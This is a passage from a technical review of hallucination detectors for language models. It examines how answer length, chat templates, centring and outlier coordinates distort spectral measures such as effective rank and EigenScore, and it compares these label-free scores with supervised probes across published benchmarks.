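With 4,096 coordinates and a source whose true dimension is also 4,096, the formula gives an effective dimension of 19.9 for 20 tokens, 39.6 for 40 and 364 for 400. Its reciprocal is almost exactly 1/n + 1/d, where n is the number of tokens and d is the number of coordinates. This agrees with the rule that Chun and colleagues derived for small samples.

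Real hidden states use far fewer directions, which weakens the effect of text length but doesn't remove it. If the random vectors spread equally over 30 directions (d = 30), the participation ratio is 11.8 for 20 tokens, 16.9 for 40 and 27.8 for 400. Length therefore affects the ratio until a text has many times more tokens than directions.

The tokens of a text are not independent. *Random neural networks match observed dimensionality of neural population recordings* (2026) derives a correction to the participation ratio that has the same form for independent samples and for successive moments of the same activity, which are correlated. Correlated activations count as fewer independent ones, so the dimension of a text should still rise with its length, but more slowly than the formula predicts for independent tokens.

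Other measures computed over tokens behave similarly. *D-Score* (Raimondi, Evangelista and colleagues, 2026) proposes counting the singular values that are at least 1/τ of the largest, for a fixed τ. This count does not adjust for length and can be as high as the number of tokens. For example, 20 random token vectors with 4,096 coordinates have singular values between about 59 and 69, and 40 such vectors have singular values between about 58 and 70. For any τ above about 1.25, the D-Score is therefore 20 for the shorter text and 40 for the longer one.

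Raimondi and colleagues expect a text that conflicts with the model's knowledge to add directions to the hidden states. They prove that the score rises by at least q if a text adds q sufficiently strong directions perpendicular to the existing ones. The proof also holds if the new directions come from an extra clause on another subject. They acknowledge that a complex but true text can raise the score.

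### Why dividing by length is not enough

Dividing the dimension by the number of tokens does not always correct for sequence length. It works for random vectors in 4,096 directions, where the ratio stays close to 1. With 30 directions, the ratio falls from 0.59 for 20 tokens to 0.42 for 40 and 0.07 for 400, so the division makes longer texts seem to have a lower dimension.

*Self-Attention as Transport* (Dahlem, Maniloff and Misiura, 2026) reports the same overcorrection in GPT-2. One of its spectral features had a correlation of 0.78 with length. Dividing that feature by the square root of the length changed the correlation to −0.61.

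LLM-Check's hidden score is a mean of logarithms, so it already includes a division by length, but it can still increase with length. Dahlem and colleagues point out that a log(n − 1) term remains for n tokens when the method centres the hidden states. Each eigenvalue is a sum over all tokens, so it grows roughly in proportion to n if the hidden states of the added tokens lie along the same directions. Going from 20 to 40 tokens then adds about 0.7 to each logarithm, and so to their mean. Without centring, as in LLM-Check's own experiments, the term is log n instead.

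If most new tokens add new directions instead, the existing eigenvalues hardly grow and the term almost disappears, so the right correction depends on the text. This may be why *The Illusion of Progress* finds a weak and inconsistent correlation between the hidden score and length, at −0.19 for a Llama model and 0.31 for a Mistral model.

EigenTrack has a different problem. It compares the spectrum with the Marchenko–Pastur distribution, whose shape depends on the ratio of coordinates to rows. For random states with 4,096 coordinates, the non-zero eigenvalues should lie between about 139 and 190 with 25 rows, but between about 65 and 101 with 50. These ranges do not overlap, so a fixed reference would make one of the texts look abnormal.

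This matters less in practice as a source of length bias than Dahlem and colleagues suggest, because the number of rows stops changing once an answer fills EigenTrack's sliding window. Answers too short to fill the window could still introduce bias. So could the classifier that Ettori and colleagues train on the sequence of windows, since longer answers produce longer sequences and a recurrent network could learn to use that difference.

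### When wrong answers are longer

*The Illusion of Progress* found that wrong answers tended to be longer than correct ones and to vary more in length. It suggests as possible reasons that a model may add context and elaboration to keep a false answer coherent, and that an early mistake may lead to others that take more words.

The paper then used length itself as a detector. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, with five worked examples in the prompt and a language model as judge. Each AUROC is an average over three question-answering datasets.

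| Score | Correlation with length, Llama | Correlation with length, Mistral | AUROC, Llama | AUROC, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective rank | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.678 | 0.697 |
| EigenScore | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| Length of one answer | – | – | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Mean length of sampled answers | – | – | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Standard deviation of their lengths | – | – | 0.751 | 0.610 |

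Effective rank's AUROC was only 0.007 higher than that of single-answer length on Llama and 0.004 higher on Mistral. The correlations make it likely that much of effective rank's success comes from length. These small gaps do not prove that it measures only length, since two scores can have the same AUROC and make different mistakes.

EigenScore correlates even more strongly with length, although its matrix has one row per sampled answer regardless of the answers' length. The formula for random vectors therefore cannot explain the correlation. A more likely reason is that long answers vary more in wording. Keeping the number of rows constant removes one effect of length, but not all.

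The relationship between length and error also varies between benchmarks. Dahlem and colleagues measured a correlation of +0.70 between hallucination and response length in HaluEval, a widely used collection of correct and hallucinated answers. The correlation was −0.21 in MedHallu, which covers medicine, and −0.13 in TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. As a detector of hallucinations, length alone was almost perfect on HaluEval (AUROC 0.96), weaker on MedHallu (0.74) and close to chance on TruthfulQA (0.56). The MedHallu figure was presumably calculated by counting shorter answers as more likely to be hallucinated. A score that rises with length would therefore detect hallucinations very well on HaluEval but do worse than chance on MedHallu.

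### Labels that depend on length

Length can also affect the labels. *The Illusion of Progress* found that Mistral's answers of more than 100 tokens consistently scored below 0.3 on ROUGE-L, the study's threshold for a correct answer, whether or not they were accurate. Duplicating sentences in the answers added no information but raised the measured AUROC on Natural Questions from 0.852 to 0.964.

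In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) explain why labelling errors that depend on length are worse than ordinary ones. Errors unrelated to the detector's score add noise and may pull the AUROC towards 0.5, but they do not favour any method. If the errors and the score both depend on length, the errors change the ranking of methods.

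Marking long correct answers as wrong can make answer length look like a good error detector. Suppose two correct answers have 5 and 30 tokens, two wrong ones have 6 and 28, and the detector's score is the number of tokens. The wrong answer has the higher score in two of the four pairs of correct and wrong answers, so the AUROC is 0.5. If an overlap measure marks the 30-token answer as wrong because it is wordy, the only answer still marked correct is the shortest one, and the AUROC rises to 1.

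Santilli and colleagues tested eight uncertainty methods with seven ways of labelling answers, on four datasets and four models. They had four people judge each of 450 answers. Length baselines did well when the labels came from word overlap or the similarity of text embeddings, but came last when a language model judged the answers. The language-model judges agreed best with the human annotators. Santilli and colleagues recommend such judges, provided that researchers check them against people for each new task.

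This is compatible with the results in the table above, where length did well even with a language model as judge, because a better judge removes only the bias in the labels. If a model really does write more when it is wrong, length still predicts errors, and how often that happens depends on the model, the prompt and the dataset. *The Illusion of Progress* also counted refusals as hallucinations and notes that its models often ignored instructions to be brief. Whether length predicts errors because the labels are biased or because the model writes more when it is wrong, a measure of dimension may only be a proxy for token count that takes more computation.

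### Comparing answers of similar length

Dahlem and colleagues use a length-controlled AUROC to test whether a score contains information besides length. They sort the answers by token count, excluding the prompt, and divide them into equal-sized groups. They use the smallest number of groups for which every group has at least 25 pairs of one hallucinated and one correct answer, and a rank correlation between score and length below 0.10 in absolute value.

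Within each group, they fit a straight line that predicts the score from length and subtract the prediction from the score. They compute the AUROC of the remainder in each group, then average the AUROCs, weighting each group by its number of pairs of one hallucinated and one correct answer. For example, a group with 10 hallucinated and 10 correct answers has 100 pairs, and a group with 30 hallucinated and 1 correct has 30. If their AUROCs are 0.60 and 0.90, the result is (100 × 0.60 + 30 × 0.90)/130, or about 0.67. Length itself scores about 0.5 under this procedure.

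The control lowered the AUROC of spectral features by up to 0.28. Most of the paper's features come from attention matrices, so this number does not directly apply to effective rank. The paper's main group of features still had AUROCs between 0.62 and 0.84 after the control. However, the direction of the signal still reversed between HaluEval and MedHallu, so a threshold from one dataset would misclassify answers in the other.

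The method works poorly when hallucinated and correct answers hardly overlap in length. In HaluEval, only a few percent of the shortest quarter of answers were hallucinated, compared with about 99 percent of the longest quarter. If 98 of the 100 answers in a group are hallucinated, the group contains 196 pairs, well above the minimum, but every pair includes one of the same two correct answers, so the AUROC depends heavily on those two. Only answers of medium length provide a reliable comparison. Dahlem and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their HaluEval results as the most confounded of the three.

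They also report whichever is larger, the AUROC or 1 minus the AUROC. This uses the labels to choose the direction of the score, so even a useless feature scores at least 0.5. Controlling for length can instead understate how well a score would detect errors in use. If uncertainty makes a model write more, subtracting the effect of length also subtracts part of the effect of uncertainty, and the result measures only what the score adds beyond length.

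Not every uncertainty measure depends on length. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) tested 46 estimators and examined the role of length on RAGTruth, one of the two datasets that Raimondi and colleagues used for the D-Score. For Llama-2-13B, the hallucination rate rose from 27 percent in the shortest fifth of answers to 85 percent in the longest. Token count predicted hallucination with an AUROC of 0.75, higher than any of the estimators. Within each fifth, its AUROC was close to chance, at 0.54 to 0.57.

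Agnimo and colleagues conclude that there is no recurring dependence on length and that length does not explain the performance of every estimator. Two scores based on token probabilities stayed informative in all five length groups on Mistral-7B, with AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.75, but were near or below chance on both Llama models. The attention score's AUROC rose with length on Llama-2-13B, from 0.50 to 0.77, but showed no such trend on Mistral.

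This is good evidence that not all uncertainty scores are just measures of length. It is weaker evidence about dimension, because the estimators the paper describes rely mostly on token probabilities, attention or the text of sampled answers. The paper also covers only one dataset and three older models.

### Chat templates

Chat models take input in a template, a fixed pattern of control tokens that mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends. The base models they are trained from usually take plain text. A difference in effective dimensionality between the two can therefore come from the formatting.

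Nakamura (2026), in *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly*, compared the chat and base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B. For each of 200 harmful requests, Nakamura took the chat model's hidden state at the last prompt token and subtracted the base model's corresponding hidden state. The rank of the resulting matrix is meant to show how many directions safety training changed. Nakamura calls this measure effective rank, but it is the number of singular directions needed to capture 95 percent of the sum of squared singular values, not the entropy-based measure of the same name.

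Llama needed about 46 directions when only the chat model's input had the template, but 12 when both inputs had it. This mismatch inflated the measured rank, as a ratio to the number of coordinates, by a factor of 3.9 for Llama, 2.0 for Gemma and 2.2 for Qwen. Most of the apparent complexity of safety training in Llama came from the template's control tokens.

The same problem can arise within a single model if only one condition includes a system instruction or a roleplay setting, as in Nyoma's roleplay experiment. Even when format and length are the same, a change of topic can outweigh the effect being studied, as Yeats and colleagues found when they pooled mathematics, history and counting.

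### A mean that hides the rest

Nakamura's values of 12 to 17 directions came from uncentred matrices. Subtracting the mean raised them by a factor of 4 to 7, to between 76 and 80. In Llama, the number rose from 12.0 to 77.6.

Suppose the mean accounts for 94 percent of the total, and the remaining 6 percent is spread equally over 100 other directions. Reaching 95 percent then takes 18 directions, the mean and 17 others. Centring removes the mean, and reaching 95 percent of the remainder takes 95 directions.

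Both the centred and uncentred ranks are valid, but a difference in uncentred rank between two groups can be misleading. If one set of prompts shifts all its hidden states in the same direction, the mean grows and the uncentred rank falls, even if the states differ from one another as much as before. Wang and colleagues' effective rank and Nyoma's residual rank are both uncentred, so a change in either could come from such a shift.

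### A few very large coordinates

Centring does not help when a few coordinates vary far more than the others. In *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) found that one coordinate accounted for 59 percent of the variance in Qwen2.5-7B and 32 percent in Llama-3.1-8B. In OLMo-3-7B, the largest share was 1.4 percent.

The participation ratio was 1.0 for Qwen, 1.5 for Llama and 43 for OLMo. After standardization, which divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, the values were 39, 89 and 94. Qwen's hidden states therefore seem to lie on a line before standardization and to span dozens of directions after it.

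A coordinate with 59 percent of the variance would give a participation ratio of about 1/0.59², or 2.9, if the rest of the variance were spread thinly. The ratio is 1.0 instead, probably because other large coordinates vary with this one and together they form one dominant direction.

Large activations can also appear at particular tokens, often the first one in a text. Forty perpendicular token states of equal norm have a participation ratio of 40 without centring. If the first state becomes 50 times as long as the others, the ratio falls to 1.03. The result then depends mostly on whether the researcher includes that token in the matrix, since leaving it out gives a ratio of 39.

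Standardization is only a partial solution, because it also flattens coordinates whose high variance is meaningful. Reblitz-Richardson compared it with removing every coordinate that holds more than 5 percent of the variance. In one test of how refusal relates to moral content, the two methods led to opposite conclusions. The advice in that case is to change the prompt format or the token position, since adjusting the spectrum cannot settle the disagreement.

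Architecture also affects effective dimensionality. *Variable-Width Transformers* (Wu, Sieberling and colleagues, 2026) compares two language models with 2 billion parameters trained on the same data, one with layers of constant width and one with narrower middle layers. In the constant-width model, normalized matrix entropy fell almost to zero in the middle layers, which corresponds to an effective rank close to 1. It stayed much higher in the model with narrower middle layers. Wu and colleagues interpret the drop as a collapse of the token states into very few directions. Whatever the cause, a very low rank in a middle layer can be normal for a model and need not indicate anything about the input.

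### The same token in every row

Activation matrices with one row per input often take each row from the last token of the prompt. In a chat template, this is the same control token every time, so the token's identity adds no variation between rows. Reblitz-Richardson measured the participation ratio at this position for 240 texts and found 14.7 in OLMo-3, 8.6 in Qwen2.5 and 10.2 in Llama-3.1. At the last token of the request itself, only a few tokens away, the values were 62.8, 42.4 and 97.3, which is 4.3 to 9.5 times higher.

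The hidden states of control tokens at the start of a prompt cannot depend on later text, so they are identical for every input with the same opening. Suppose a template puts 30 such tokens before a 10-token answer. In a matrix with one row per token, three quarters of the rows are then the same whether the answer is true or false.

Duplicate rows are also a problem when estimating the uncertainty of a dimension. The usual bootstrap draws a sample of the same size from the rows, with replacement. A sample of 240 drawn this way contains about 152 different rows on average, so its dimension is too low. Reblitz-Richardson draws smaller samples without replacement instead.

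### Controls for a sound study

The best protection against length effects is to compare matrices with the same number of rows. For example, one can draw 20 random token states from every answer, compute the measure, and average over many draws. Padding a short prompt with repeated filler, as Nyoma did, equalizes the number of rows but not their variety. The bias-corrected participation ratio of Chun and colleagues is another option, but it assumes the rows are independent samples, and the tokens of a text are not independent.

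Equal numbers of rows would not have removed the effect of length on EigenScore. A study should therefore also report the AUROC of token count alone on the same answers, show how much adding the measure improves it, and repeat the comparison among answers of similar length. It should report how many hallucinated and correct answers each length group contains, since a group with only two correct answers is weak evidence. It should also choose the direction of the score, the layer and the threshold on other data before the test.

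Both conditions need the same template, the same instructions apart from the property under study, and the same token positions. Reporting the measure with and without centring, and before and after standardization, takes little extra work. If the difference between the conditions changes sign across these versions, the result depends on the preprocessing.

A measured dimension also needs a baseline. Reblitz-Richardson recommends comparing it with the maximum possible value, which is n − 1 for n centred rows, and with the value for a shuffled version of the same matrix. Shuffling each column separately keeps the variance of every coordinate but destroys the correlations between them. At the control token before the reply, the real values were only 4 to 8 percent of the shuffled ones. An absolute cut-off is less useful because small samples can fall below it through sample size alone. For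 example, a rule that treats participation ratios below 30 as abnormal needs about 120 rows to be meaningful.

Finally, the measure should give the correct result when the answer is known. Nakamura trained a small network with 128 units and changed its activations along a single direction. The measured ratio was 0.008, or about 1/128, as expected, and it rose when the changes involved more directions.

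Reblitz-Richardson describes a failed test of whether the direction for refusal in OLMo-3 lies within a subspace for moral content. Directions known to concern moral content scored only 0.40 to 0.47 at the control token, while the top 5 percent of random directions scored above 0.557, so a low score for refusal there could not have shown that refusal was unrelated to morality. A comparable check on a claim that conflict or uncertainty raises dimension would be to add variation of a known size, in a known number of directions, to real hidden states at the same layer and with the same number of tokens, and see whether the measure detects it.

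## How the measures compare with supervised probes

Supervised probes usually detect hallucinations better than label-free geometric scores, sometimes by a wide margin. But part of the published margin comes from how the experiments supply answers and choose settings, and a probe can lose its advantage on a dataset it was not trained on.

### The same answers for every detector

Li and colleagues made the broadest comparison. Their benchmark, OpenHalDet, runs 16 detectors on 17 datasets and evaluates them all on the same answers and labels. The detectors include EigenScore, which measures how far the hidden states of sampled answers spread, and SAPLMA, a supervised probe that Azaria and Mitchell introduced in 2023. OpenHalDet's version of SAPLMA is a small neural network with two hidden layers. Li's group trained it separately for each dataset on 60 percent of the labelled answers and tested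 it on 20 percent.

The table gives the AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and includes two other label-free scores. Lexical similarity compares the wording of the same sampled answers that EigenScore uses, and perplexity uses the token probabilities of a single answer.

| Task | EigenScore | Lexical similarity | Perplexity | SAPLMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering (8 datasets) | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
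| Answers from retrieved documents | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Summarization | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Mathematics | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Science problems | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Code | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Tool use | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Multilingual questions | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Average of all 17 datasets | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

SAPLMA's average lead over EigenScore is 0.16 on this model and between 0.09 and 0.15 on the other three models with full results. Labels explain only part of this lead, because perplexity, which needs neither labels nor extra answers, also averaged higher than EigenScore on all four models. On this model, perplexity's average is about two thirds of the way from EigenScore's to SAPLMA's. ICR Probe, a classifier that uses hidden states and attention maps, averaged 0.61 on Llama-3.1-8B, slightly less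 than EigenScore, even though it is trained with labels.

The near-tie on code comes from two opposite results. SAPLMA led by 0.81 to 0.70 on HumanEval, and EigenScore led by 0.75 to 0.61 on MBPP. The HumanEval test set has only 33 answers, and for the smaller Llama-3.2-3B the 95 percent confidence interval of SAPLMA's AUROC runs from 0.56 to 0.94. EigenScore was also the best detector on MBPP for that model, but it scored only 0.53 there for both Qwen models, so it does not reliably do well on code.

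### Settings that helped or hurt EigenScore

OpenHalDet's version of EigenScore samples five answers instead of the original ten, uses the last layer by default instead of a middle one, and averages the hidden states over an answer's tokens instead of taking the last token's. Chen and colleagues had found that middle layers and the last token worked better, so the benchmark probably underestimates their method. The effect could be large, since Wang, Cao and colleagues raised EigenScore's AUROC considerably just by choosing a different token.

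Li's group also helps EigenScore by using the test labels to fix the direction of each score on the full test set. An AUROC of 0.45 then becomes 0.55, and a high EigenScore can count as a sign of hallucination on one dataset and of correctness on another. This is why none of the benchmark's AUROCs is below 0.50, although a useless detector should fall below that value about half the time.

On small test sets, this rule of choosing the better direction makes an uninformative score look predictive. The published HumanEval percentages are consistent with 23 answers in one class and 10 in the other. With that split, the AUROC of a score unrelated to correctness has a standard error of about 0.11, so choosing the better direction would give an average of about 0.59. SAPLMA gains less from the rule because its training has already set the direction of its score.

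The probe also has an advantage, because GPT-4o-mini produced both the training labels and the test labels. If GPT-4o-mini makes systematic mistakes, SAPLMA can learn them and score higher by repeating them on the test set, which a fixed formula cannot do. Because there are biases on both sides, the ranking is more trustworthy than the size of the gap.

### When the prompt contains the answer

Many experiments test detectors on benchmark answers rather than answers the model wrote. They feed a correct and a hallucinated answer separately through the network and check whether a detector can tell them apart. Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) argue in *PARALLAX* that this practice has inflated much of the reported progress. They tested 22 detectors on six datasets with Llama-3.3-70B, and a few of the detectors on eleven other models. In four of the datasets, the prompt includes the text of the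 answers, so a detector might succeed by matching words.

To measure this leak, they computed the word overlap between hallucinated and reference answers without using the network. The overlap alone had an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval. Nobody could deploy this baseline, because it needs the reference answer, but it shows how well a detector could do by comparing texts. They tested the leak more directly with DRIFT, their own supervised probe, which is a logistic regression on the differences between hidden states at four upper layers. Its AUROC on HaluEval fell from 0.96 to 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers.

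The table compares the text baseline with EigenScore and two supervised probes on Llama-3.3-70B. According to the paper, only RAGTruth and HaluBench have no answer text in the prompt.

| Dataset | Text overlap | EigenScore | SAPLMA | DRIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.96 |
| MedHallu | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Legal questions | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
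| RAGTruth | – | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| HaluBench | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

On HaluBench, the two probes did far better than any label-free detector. The paper describes the label-free detectors as near chance there, although some reached 0.67. It also puts text overlap at about 0.50, but its table gives 0.77. If the table is right, wording may account for part of the probes' score of 0.91.

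The paper concludes that all 22 methods score between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, which tests whether answers are faithful to retrieved documents. However, its table lists 0.39 for PRISM, a supervised probe, and 0.78 for activation variance. Activation variance measures how much each coordinate of the hidden state varies over ten sampled answers, so it is closely related to EigenScore. Its score would be the best on the dataset by a wide margin, but the paper does not discuss it. Until someone checks that number, it is unclear whether every method fails on RAGTruth or only most of them.

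EigenScore's four results of exactly 0.50 also look odd. The paper's reproducibility notes list a temperature of 0 for all text generation, which makes the model always pick the most probable token. Ten samples would then be identical, and EigenScore would have no variation to measure. But the methods section describes ten stochastic samples, so the notes may not apply to EigenScore. Either way, the low score on HaluEval does not seem inherent to the method. Li and colleagues ran EigenScore on the same Llama-3.3-70B with questions from HaluEval, let the model write its own answers, and found an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.80 for SAPLMA.

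### Why supplied answers defeat sampling

Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, gives a simpler reason why EigenScore fails in such experiments. The study compares detectors on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, quantized to 4 bits per weight so that they run on a consumer graphics card with 8 GB of memory. On four datasets of 400 items each, linear probes had AUROCs between 0.904 and 1.000, while EigenScore's were between 0.433 and 0.529.

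In this design, each prompt appears once with a true answer and once with a false one. The probe reads the hidden state at the end of the supplied answer. EigenScore samples ten new continuations of the prompt and does not use the supplied answer. For the prompt "The capital of France is", its expected score is the same whether the benchmark supplied "Paris" or "Berlin", so its AUROC has to be close to 0.5. Aiersilan therefore does not treat the result as evidence against sampling methods in general. The same problem probably affects EigenScore's results on the datasets in the table above that supply answers.

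The probes' results also need some caution. On HaluEval, the linear probes reached 0.997 or more, but Hussain and Kantarcioglu had reached 0.98 on that benchmark by comparing texts alone. The synthetic dataset draws its 400 items from only 78 facts, so many of the test items probably also appeared in training. For each dataset, the study used the test results to choose the best layer to report, and each test set has about 80 items. The figures for TruthfulQA (0.90 to 0.92) and for FEVER, a set of claims checked against Wikipedia (0.92 to 0.96), are more informative. They show that a probe can still work on a model with 4-bit weights, but there was no full-precision run to show whether the lower precision reduces its performance.

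A probe's performance also depends on how it is implemented. Hussain and Kantarcioglu found that SAPLMA scored 0.54 on HaluEval, while Aiersilan's linear probe, which uses the same basic method, was almost perfect on questions from the same benchmark.

### A shift in position, with the same spread

Even with fair settings, there is reason to expect probes to do better, because they use where hidden states lie, while a spectrum describes how far they spread. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) measured how much of the difference between the hidden states of true and false answers is a difference in position, using three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and three datasets with supplied answers (*The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*).

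The direction δ = μ₁ − μ₀, where μ₀ is the mean hidden state of the factual answers and μ₁ that of the hallucinated ones, accounts for less than 3 percent of the variance in the hidden states. The two means are about 1.5 standard deviations apart along δ. Two normal distributions that far apart would give an AUROC of Φ(1.5/√2), or about 0.86, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The measured AUROC was 0.834 for the position along δ alone and 0.952 for a logistic regression on all the coordinates.

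A measure of spread cannot detect a pure shift. If the hidden states of false answers are an exact copy of those of true answers, moved by δ, then the two groups have the same eigenvalues once each is centred, and therefore the same participation ratio, effective rank and log-determinant score. A spectral measure also cannot use the knowledge that one direction matters more than the others, because rotating all the hidden states leaves the spectrum unchanged.

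Lee's group reports that the 20 largest eigenvalues of the two classes were nearly identical, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.98. These correlations are weaker evidence of similarity than they appear, because any two lists of numbers that fall steeply from large to small correlate strongly, and a correlation ignores differences in scale. For example, eigenvalues of 9, 4, 1 and 1 correlate perfectly with 90, 40, 10 and 10, but their log-determinant scores differ by 2.3.

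When the researchers removed δ from the hidden states, the AUROC fell to 0.499, and they conclude that the shift is necessary for detection. But for a linear classifier, this result is almost mathematically guaranteed. Once the two classes have the same mean, any weighted sum of the coordinates has the same average in both, and the best-fitting logistic regression sets every weight to zero. Testing a non-linear classifier on the unaltered hidden states is more informative. A small neural network differed from logistic regression by at most 0.002 in every test, so there was little sign of a signal that a linear probe would miss.

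Although the means differ only along δ, the other coordinates raise the AUROC from 0.834 to 0.952 because the probe can use them to cancel noise. For example, if two coordinates each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.8, and false answers are higher by 1 on the first coordinate only, then the first coordinate alone gives an AUROC of 0.76. Subtracting 0.8 times the second coordinate leaves the shift at 1 but reduces the standard deviation to 0.6, which raises the AUROC to 0.88. With thousands of coordinates, estimating all these correlations takes many examples. A method that pulls the estimated correlations towards a simpler pattern reached 0.920, 73 percent of the way from 0.834 to 0.952.

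The study also lists label-free baselines. EigenScore averaged 0.565, and LLM-Check, the method that introduced the hidden score, got exactly 0.500 on every dataset. Neither figure is strong evidence of how well the methods work. EigenScore was again used to score supplied answers, which it does not take into account. LLM-Check's identical values probably arose because the researchers stored only the last token's hidden state for each text, while the hidden score needs the states of all its tokens. The experiment therefore explains why probes work, but it does not measure how well a spread score would do on answers the model wrote itself.

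### Probes on unfamiliar data

The direction δ differs greatly between datasets. Lee and colleagues found an average absolute cosine of 0.12 between the directions from different datasets, or an angle of about 83 degrees. Random directions in a space of 4,000 dimensions would have an average of 0.013, so the directions are related, but only slightly. A shift of 1.5 standard deviations along one direction is a shift of only 0.18 along another at that angle. If the noise were equal in all directions, the AUROC along the second direction would be about 0.55.

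When the researchers split TruthfulQA into two halves with different question categories, the cosine between the halves' directions was 0.85. They take this as evidence that the directions reflect different types of hallucination more than quirks of each dataset. But the two halves also share a format, a source and a way of writing wrong answers, so the comparison shows that δ is stable within a dataset but not why it changes between datasets.

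A Mistral-7B probe adapted to a new dataset using 500 labelled examples had an average AUROC of 0.70, compared with 0.93 for a probe trained fully on that dataset. Changing who writes the answers can hurt performance just as much. In a small test with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on TruthfulQA, a direction derived from supplied answers had an AUROC of 0.943 on supplied answers but 0.477 on 817 answers the model had written itself. This second failure is more worrying because a detector in use has to work on the model's own answers.

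Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained DRIFT on each of their six datasets and tested it on the other five. The average score over these 30 combinations is 0.50. The best transfer was from HaluEval to HaluBench (0.725), and the worst was from RAGTruth to HaluBench (0.307), where the probe tended to rank the answers in the wrong order. Some of these probes had learned little in the first place. The one trained on RAGTruth, for example, scored only 0.437 on RAGTruth itself. The within-dataset results in this experiment are also lower than in the paper's main table (0.804 instead of 0.915 on HaluBench), so the setups must have differed.

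On TruthfulQA, the DRIFT probes trained on other datasets scored between 0.48 and 0.60, and EigenScore scored 0.59. In this comparison, the probes' advantage disappeared when they were trained without labels from the target dataset. OpenHalDet trains and tests its probes on the same dataset, so its SAPLMA results come from conditions that favour the probe.

Geometric scores are sensitive to the domain too. On Llama-3.1-8B, EigenScore's AUROC in OpenHalDet ranged from 0.51 on summaries to 0.78 on one set of arithmetic problems, even with the direction chosen separately for each dataset. Yin's local intrinsic dimension, which worked on Llama-2, was close to chance on newer models. A score with no training set can't overfit to one, but its meaning can still change across datasets and models.

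### Sign, threshold and layer

Researchers who use a label-free measure still have to decide whether a high value is a bad sign, what threshold to set and which layer to use, and they often use labels to make these decisions.

The sign is the most basic of the three. Dahlem and colleagues studied conductance, a property of attention matrices that is low when attention concentrates on a few positions and high when it spreads over many. Hallucinated answers had low conductance on HaluEval and high conductance on MedHallu. If a score has an AUROC of 0.75 on one dataset and is equally strong in the opposite direction on another, a user who keeps the original sign will get 0.25 on the second, which is worse than guessing. Dahlem and colleagues say that computing the features requires no labels, but using them for decisions requires a modest labelled set to fix the sign and the threshold.

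Scores based on hidden states can also reverse. Activation variance had an AUROC of 0.82 on HaluBench but 0.27 on TruthfulQA. Hussain and Kantarcioglu explain that many false answers in TruthfulQA are popular myths, which the model repeats with little variation. Reversing the sign turns the 0.27 into 0.73. HalluShift, a score based on the angle between the hidden states of two layers, had an AUROC of 0.31 on HaluBench, which OpenHalDet's rule would turn into 0.69. In both cases, the detector looks moderately useful rather than broken only if the researcher uses the labels to choose its direction.

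Choosing the sign takes few labels. If the true AUROC is 0.62, about 30 labelled answers of each kind are enough to get the sign right 95 percent of the time. At 0.75, fewer than ten of each kind are enough. But the sign may change between domains, so it needs to be checked in each new one.

Setting a threshold can require more labels. A team can set one without labels by flagging, say, the highest tenth of all scores, but then it doesn't know how many of the flagged answers are correct. Estimating a false-alarm rate of 5 percent to within 2 percentage points takes roughly 450 answers known to be correct, and a probe needs the same check. A team that has those labels and some examples of false answers could probably train a probe with them.

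Someone training a probe can choose its layer using the labels they already have. Fixing the layer in advance also loses little performance. In the experiments of Lee and colleagues, the middle layer gave an average AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.952 for the best layer, though the last layer reached only 0.918. For geometric scores, there are automatic rules, such as choosing a layer from its intrinsic dimension, but the rule that Yin's group proposed often selected poor layers in newer models. A study that picks the sign and layer by their test-set results reports the best result a label-free score could achieve, and a user without labels should expect worse.

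### Computing time and the number of labels

Scores based on several sampled answers are slow to compute. Li and colleagues timed the detectors on up to 100 examples from each of four datasets with Llama-3.2-3B. EigenScore took an average of 434 seconds per dataset, compared with 4.6 for SAPLMA and 4.5 for perplexity. EigenScore spent most of that time generating five extra answers per question. With Llama-3.3-70B, Hussain and Kantarcioglu needed about six hours per dataset for EigenScore, while SAPLMA added about a tenth of a second per prompt once the hidden states were available. Scores computed from one forward pass, such as matrix entropy, avoid the extra generation, so their comparison with probes depends more on accuracy and the need for labels than on time.

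The timing experiment also shows that a probe does worse with too few labels. With at most 100 examples per dataset, and so about 60 for training, SAPLMA's average AUROC was 0.58 and EigenScore's was 0.73. On the full versions of the same four datasets, SAPLMA averaged 0.72 and EigenScore 0.66. EigenScore needs no training, so its change of 0.07 roughly indicates how noisy the small experiment was. SAPLMA's change was twice as large, and it improved with more labels, as expected.

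Other experiments suggest a few hundred labels are enough. On TruthfulQA, SAPLMA and DRIFT came close to their best results with 250. Lee and colleagues found that a probe restricted to three directions did better than a logistic regression on all the coordinates with 200 labels or fewer, but worse with 500 or more. At the price Rykov's group paid for GPT-4o annotations, less than a cent each, 500 labels would cost under five dollars. Human annotation, or facts that are hard to look up, would cost much more, and a probe that does not transfer needs new labels for each domain.

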